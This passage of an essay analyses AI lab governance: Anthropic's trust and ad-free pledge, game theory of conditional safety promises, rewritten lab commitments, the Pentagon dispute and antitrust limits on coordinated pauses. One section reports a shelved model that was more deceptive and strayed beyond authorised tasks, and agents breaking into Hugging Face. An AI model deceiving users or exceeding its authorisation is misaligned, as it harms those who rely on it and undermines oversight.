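Anthropic wanted the trust to leave questions like advertising alone. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy" and expected them to concentrate on extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from future models.

The trustees could still argue that ads in private conversations conflict with responsible development, and nothing in the trust's purpose rules that out. They could advise against the plan, look for four votes on the board and, if necessary, replace the three directors only they choose. But if the founders wanted ads, the trustees would need the seventh director's vote and would risk being overridden on a decision most people would consider commercial. They could also accept OpenAI's argument about free access, and nobody could easily sue them for that.

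The trustees' choice of directors doesn't suggest that they screen for opposition to ads. Reed Hastings, whom they appointed, said in 2022 that he had been wrong to keep advertising off Netflix for so long. He might judge ads in an AI assistant differently from ads on a streaming service, but he would know the financial case for them well.

The trustees would be more useful against a hidden breach. Outsiders could not see whether a hotel had paid Anthropic a commission for a booking made through Claude, but the trustees can ask for the company's records. Anthropic might refuse to name a customer, but it would have more trouble justifying a refusal to say whether it takes commissions at all. The trustees have no known duty to tell the public what they find, so the information would help only if they were willing to act on it.

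For now the founders are a stronger protection against ads than the trust is. They made the no-ads pledge, and investors who want advertising revenue cannot outvote them. WhatsApp's founders could be outvoted after they sold to Facebook. Anthropic's founders also have little immediate need for the money. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments come due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is less than it raised in November. But the commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, and the share structure doesn't stop the founders from changing their minds when later bills arrive.

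The trust's role would grow as the founders left. Once the founders' special share lapsed, ordinary stockholders, many of whom would probably welcome ads, would elect three directors. The trust would still choose three by itself and nominate the seventh, and the founders would no longer control the committee that has to accept the nominee. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The no-ads pledge would then depend on trustees who never made it, and on whether they considered sponsored links their responsibility.

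## Do promises about deployment survive when rivals do not make them?

Trustees, founders and attorneys general can stop investors from making a company drop a promise, but they have no power over its competitors. This matters most when a company promises to hold back a dangerous AI system. If rivals release similar systems, the company loses customers to them, and the harm may happen anyway.

### The price of waiting alone

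Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model whose safeguards are unfinished. They compete for $20 billion a year in profit, which they split equally if both wait or both release. If only one releases, it takes 80% of the profit. Every release also costs each company an expected $3 billion a year, because an accident with either model would bring public distrust and hurried laws for the whole industry.

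| A's profit, then B's ($ billions a year) | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| A releases | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the race between AI labs.

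If A promises to wait whatever happens, B releases and earns $13 billion, while A earns $1 billion. A could add $3 billion a year by breaking its promise. The promise does not change that incentive, so A will keep it only if a law, a penalty or its own conscience stops A from breaking it.

A conditional promise is more stable. If A promises to wait only as long as B does, B can expect the $13 billion it earns by releasing first to fall to $4 billion once A responds, so B does better to wait and earn $10 billion. If B makes the same promise, A cannot profit for long by releasing first either. A can also respond to a release by B without breaking its promise.

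This steadiness leaves the public worse off if B releases anyway, because people then face two unsafe models instead of the one they would have faced if A had made and kept an unconditional promise. A must also judge whether B's safeguards are good enough, and A profits from deciding that they are not.

Conditional promises also depend on how quickly a lab responds to a rival's release. Suppose A finds out so late that B keeps 80% of the profit even after A releases too. B then earns $10 billion a year, as much as it would have earned by waiting, plus an extra $3 billion for each year A failed to respond. A would lose $2 billion a year by responding and earn $1 billion a year by doing nothing, so its threat to respond is not credible. In AI, a lead of a few months might be enough to cause this.

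The condition also gets harder to meet with more rivals. If six rivals each independently have a 90% chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that all six do is about 53%.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, while Amazon and Microsoft stayed in. Google withdrew partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

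On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, among other things. Outsiders could have identified a breach of the old wording because it ruled out a kind of product, but the new wording describes a process, and Google could build a weapon without breaking it. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis justified the change by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. By then OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies.

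OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework allowed it to deploy "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below", meaning models it rated no higher than medium-risk after adding safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

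These steps limit how far OpenAI can go, and having to announce a change makes a quiet retreat harder. But OpenAI decides what counts as comparable, and one careless competitor is enough to trigger the clause.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's change in February 2026 caused more anger, because many people had thought its promise was unconditional. In the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. It later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, published as *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but says "we cannot commit to following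 them unilaterally."

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. So Anthropic's promise had been broadly conditional on its rivals for sixteen months, although the company did little to correct people who believed otherwise.

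Anthropic's (2026) main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave three other reasons. It had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and the slower laboratory studies remain inconclusive. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. Some of the protections it might need later are more than any one company can provide, and it cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

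Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new flexibility with being tied "to the mast", as Ulysses was, so the company knew it was choosing not to bind itself.

Two of the new commitments still require Anthropic to delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it keeps its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. In the terms of the table, Anthropic will wait if B waits or if B has nothing to release. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

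Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from modest ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Labs rarely know much about each other's precautions, so the new wording gives Anthropic a reason to continue where the old wording gave it a reason to wait.

Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious, and releasing a model without the required safeguards would have caused a scandal. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending the release would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new disclosures that came with it. If competition is the real problem, they say, Anthropic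 should have lobbied harder for regulation.

They nevertheless came to prefer the change, because they had never thought Anthropic would pause and would rather it admitted this than maintained a promise it did not intend to honour. Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including models that only its staff use. The old thresholds had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

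These arguments work against a promise that nobody believes, but they undervalue one that people half believe. Anthropic says its old policy made it develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It also says it could do this at a reasonable cost, so even a promise with an escape clause changed its behaviour when keeping it was manageable. Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

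### Limits that Anthropic kept

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. That day Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

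On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Huamani (2026) notes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can also bar the use of Claude in defence work.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the contract Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million. That is less than four days of sales at the company's revenue for the first quarter of 2026, which Rijo gives as $4.7 billion. The ban on defence work put much more revenue at risk, since it affects other companies that buy Claude. In court filings in March 2026, Anthropic's executives said the government's action could cut that year's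 revenue by billions of dollars.

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government in one case, calling its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised.

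Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, promises like Anthropic's will become more expensive to keep, because a government customer could treat a supplier's firmness about its limits as a reason to distrust the product.

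### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

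The decision set OpenAI back some weeks in a market where a new model can quickly attract customers. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it, because a business will not want to give its files to an agent that deceives it and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another scandal would have invited regulation. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than withholding a model that customers wanted and that endangered only other people.

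### What separated the two groups

Anthropic dropped one promise and kept another within three days, so the character of its managers and the structure of its board cannot explain the difference. In both cases, the harm also looked likely to happen whether or not Anthropic kept its promise. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost its contract, although OpenAI's limits were reportedly similar.

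Anthropic's potential losses from refusing Hegseth had a rough limit. It could lose a contract and the sales that depended on defence work, but it could survive without them. The potential losses from pausing development have no such limit, because nobody knows how far ahead a rival would get or how many customers would come back.

The promise to limit military use was also easier for managers to keep than a promise to pause. The limits were already in Anthropic's terms, and Hegseth needed the company's consent to remove them, so managers only had to refuse. Pausing would have meant ordering thousands of people to stop work while competitors carried on.

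Limits on use can also bring rewards that a pause does not. The people who moved to Claude in March saw what Anthropic had refused and admired it for that. They would probably have been less enthusiastic about a company that had stopped improving its product.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reworded their promises before any event forced them to choose between the promise and the business. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. If companies rewrite the promises they expect to be hard to keep, the ones left to be tested will mostly be easy to keep. The Pentagon limits and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore make labs look more resolute than they are, and there are too few cases to tell which explanation matters most.

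### Bills that assume growth

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8 billion. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, which suggests that much of the larger figure was never firm.

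A pause on new models would not stop sales of existing ones, and the money Anthropic raised in November would cover its bills for some time. The greater danger is that customers would switch to a rival's newer model and not come back. Anthropic made its commitments on the assumption that customers would stay and spend several times as much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. The filing also describes slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Having told investors this, Anthropic would find it very hard to stop alone.

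Debt is only part of the explanation, however. Google funds its AI from large advertising profits and owed outside suppliers no comparable sum when it dropped its weapons pledge.

### Binding every lab at once

A rule that applied to both companies in the table would remove the dilemma if the penalty for releasing were larger than the $3 billion a year each gains by doing so. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is far too small, and the White House Accord has no penalty.

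More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signers, who included Amodei, cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models.

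*AI*, a newsletter article (Parekh 2026), explains how these would work. Labs would have to assess internal models as well as products. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The evaluators would have employee-like access, much as bank examiners do. Amodei would rather hold back models that have dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards than cap the computing power labs may use, because holding models back rewards companies for making them safer.

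The proposed waiting period shows how much more a company will accept if its rivals must accept it too. Amodei suggests a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Parekh reports that Anthropic already makes itself wait, but for only 14 days.

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Under their proposal, each company would have to judge for itself whether the others were complying, which is the weak point of any conditional promise.

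Critics distrust a slowdown plan from a company near the front of the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning when it asked for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown could help protect Anthropic's lead even if Amodei means what he writes. But his November plan would let a government agency block models, including Anthropic's.

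Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Prospects for a federal law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects resistance from the White House. Such a law would also bind only companies within US reach, so Chinese labs would not be covered unless the two governments agreed on something similar.

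### Why the labs cannot simply agree

The companies could try to escape the dilemma by making a joint agreement, but American antitrust law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to bring products to market.

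A safety defence might fail even if a judge agreed to hear it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, so a lab's lawyers have reason to advise against even an agreement that might be legal.

Felstead also notes that the features that would make a pause effective (firm commitments, checks on each other and consequences for cheating) are evidence of an unlawful agreement. A lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk but achieves little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked all labs to stop training their largest models for six months, and none did. As a middle course, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger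 the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though still risky.

The conditional promise has the same legal problem. "We will slow down if you do" is the steadiest kind of promise in the two-company example, but it also sounds like an offer to a competitor. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that this exchange was part of an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

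Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The Trump administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

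The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss when to release products could also discuss prices. An article in Lawfare suggests a narrower protection, modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. But that would cover the exchange of warnings more easily than an agreement to stop work. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at specified danger levels, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

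### Why an ad-free pledge is different

Claude users still get the ad-free product Anthropic promised them when OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT, whereas a rival's dangerous model would undo the benefit of Anthropic's restraint. The contrast with ChatGPT may even attract customers, as the Super Bowl campaign seems to have done on a small scale. Anthropic therefore does not need to make the pledge conditional on what OpenAI does.

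The pledge also costs Anthropic little for now. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year in August, and in April Claude had about a third as many daily users in the United States as ChatGPT. If Anthropic could earn as much per user from ads, it would be giving up roughly $340 million a year, or about 0.5% of its sales at the third-quarter rate. The estimate is crude because the ads run in many countries, while the user figures are older and cover only the United States. If ad income per user grew tenfold, Anthropic would be giving up about 5% of those sales.

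Amodei thinks a lab can also benefit from making safety promises that its rivals do not, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which gives his account some support. But publishing a framework costs little, and no rival has copied the ad-free pledge, which would cost OpenAI $1 billion a year to match.

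Competition could still weaken the pledge indirectly. If OpenAI spends its ad income on a much better free service, Anthropic will have to fund a comparable one from subscriptions and business sales, or let its free version fall behind. Users who dislike ads may accept a slightly worse assistant to avoid them, but probably not one that is a year out of date.
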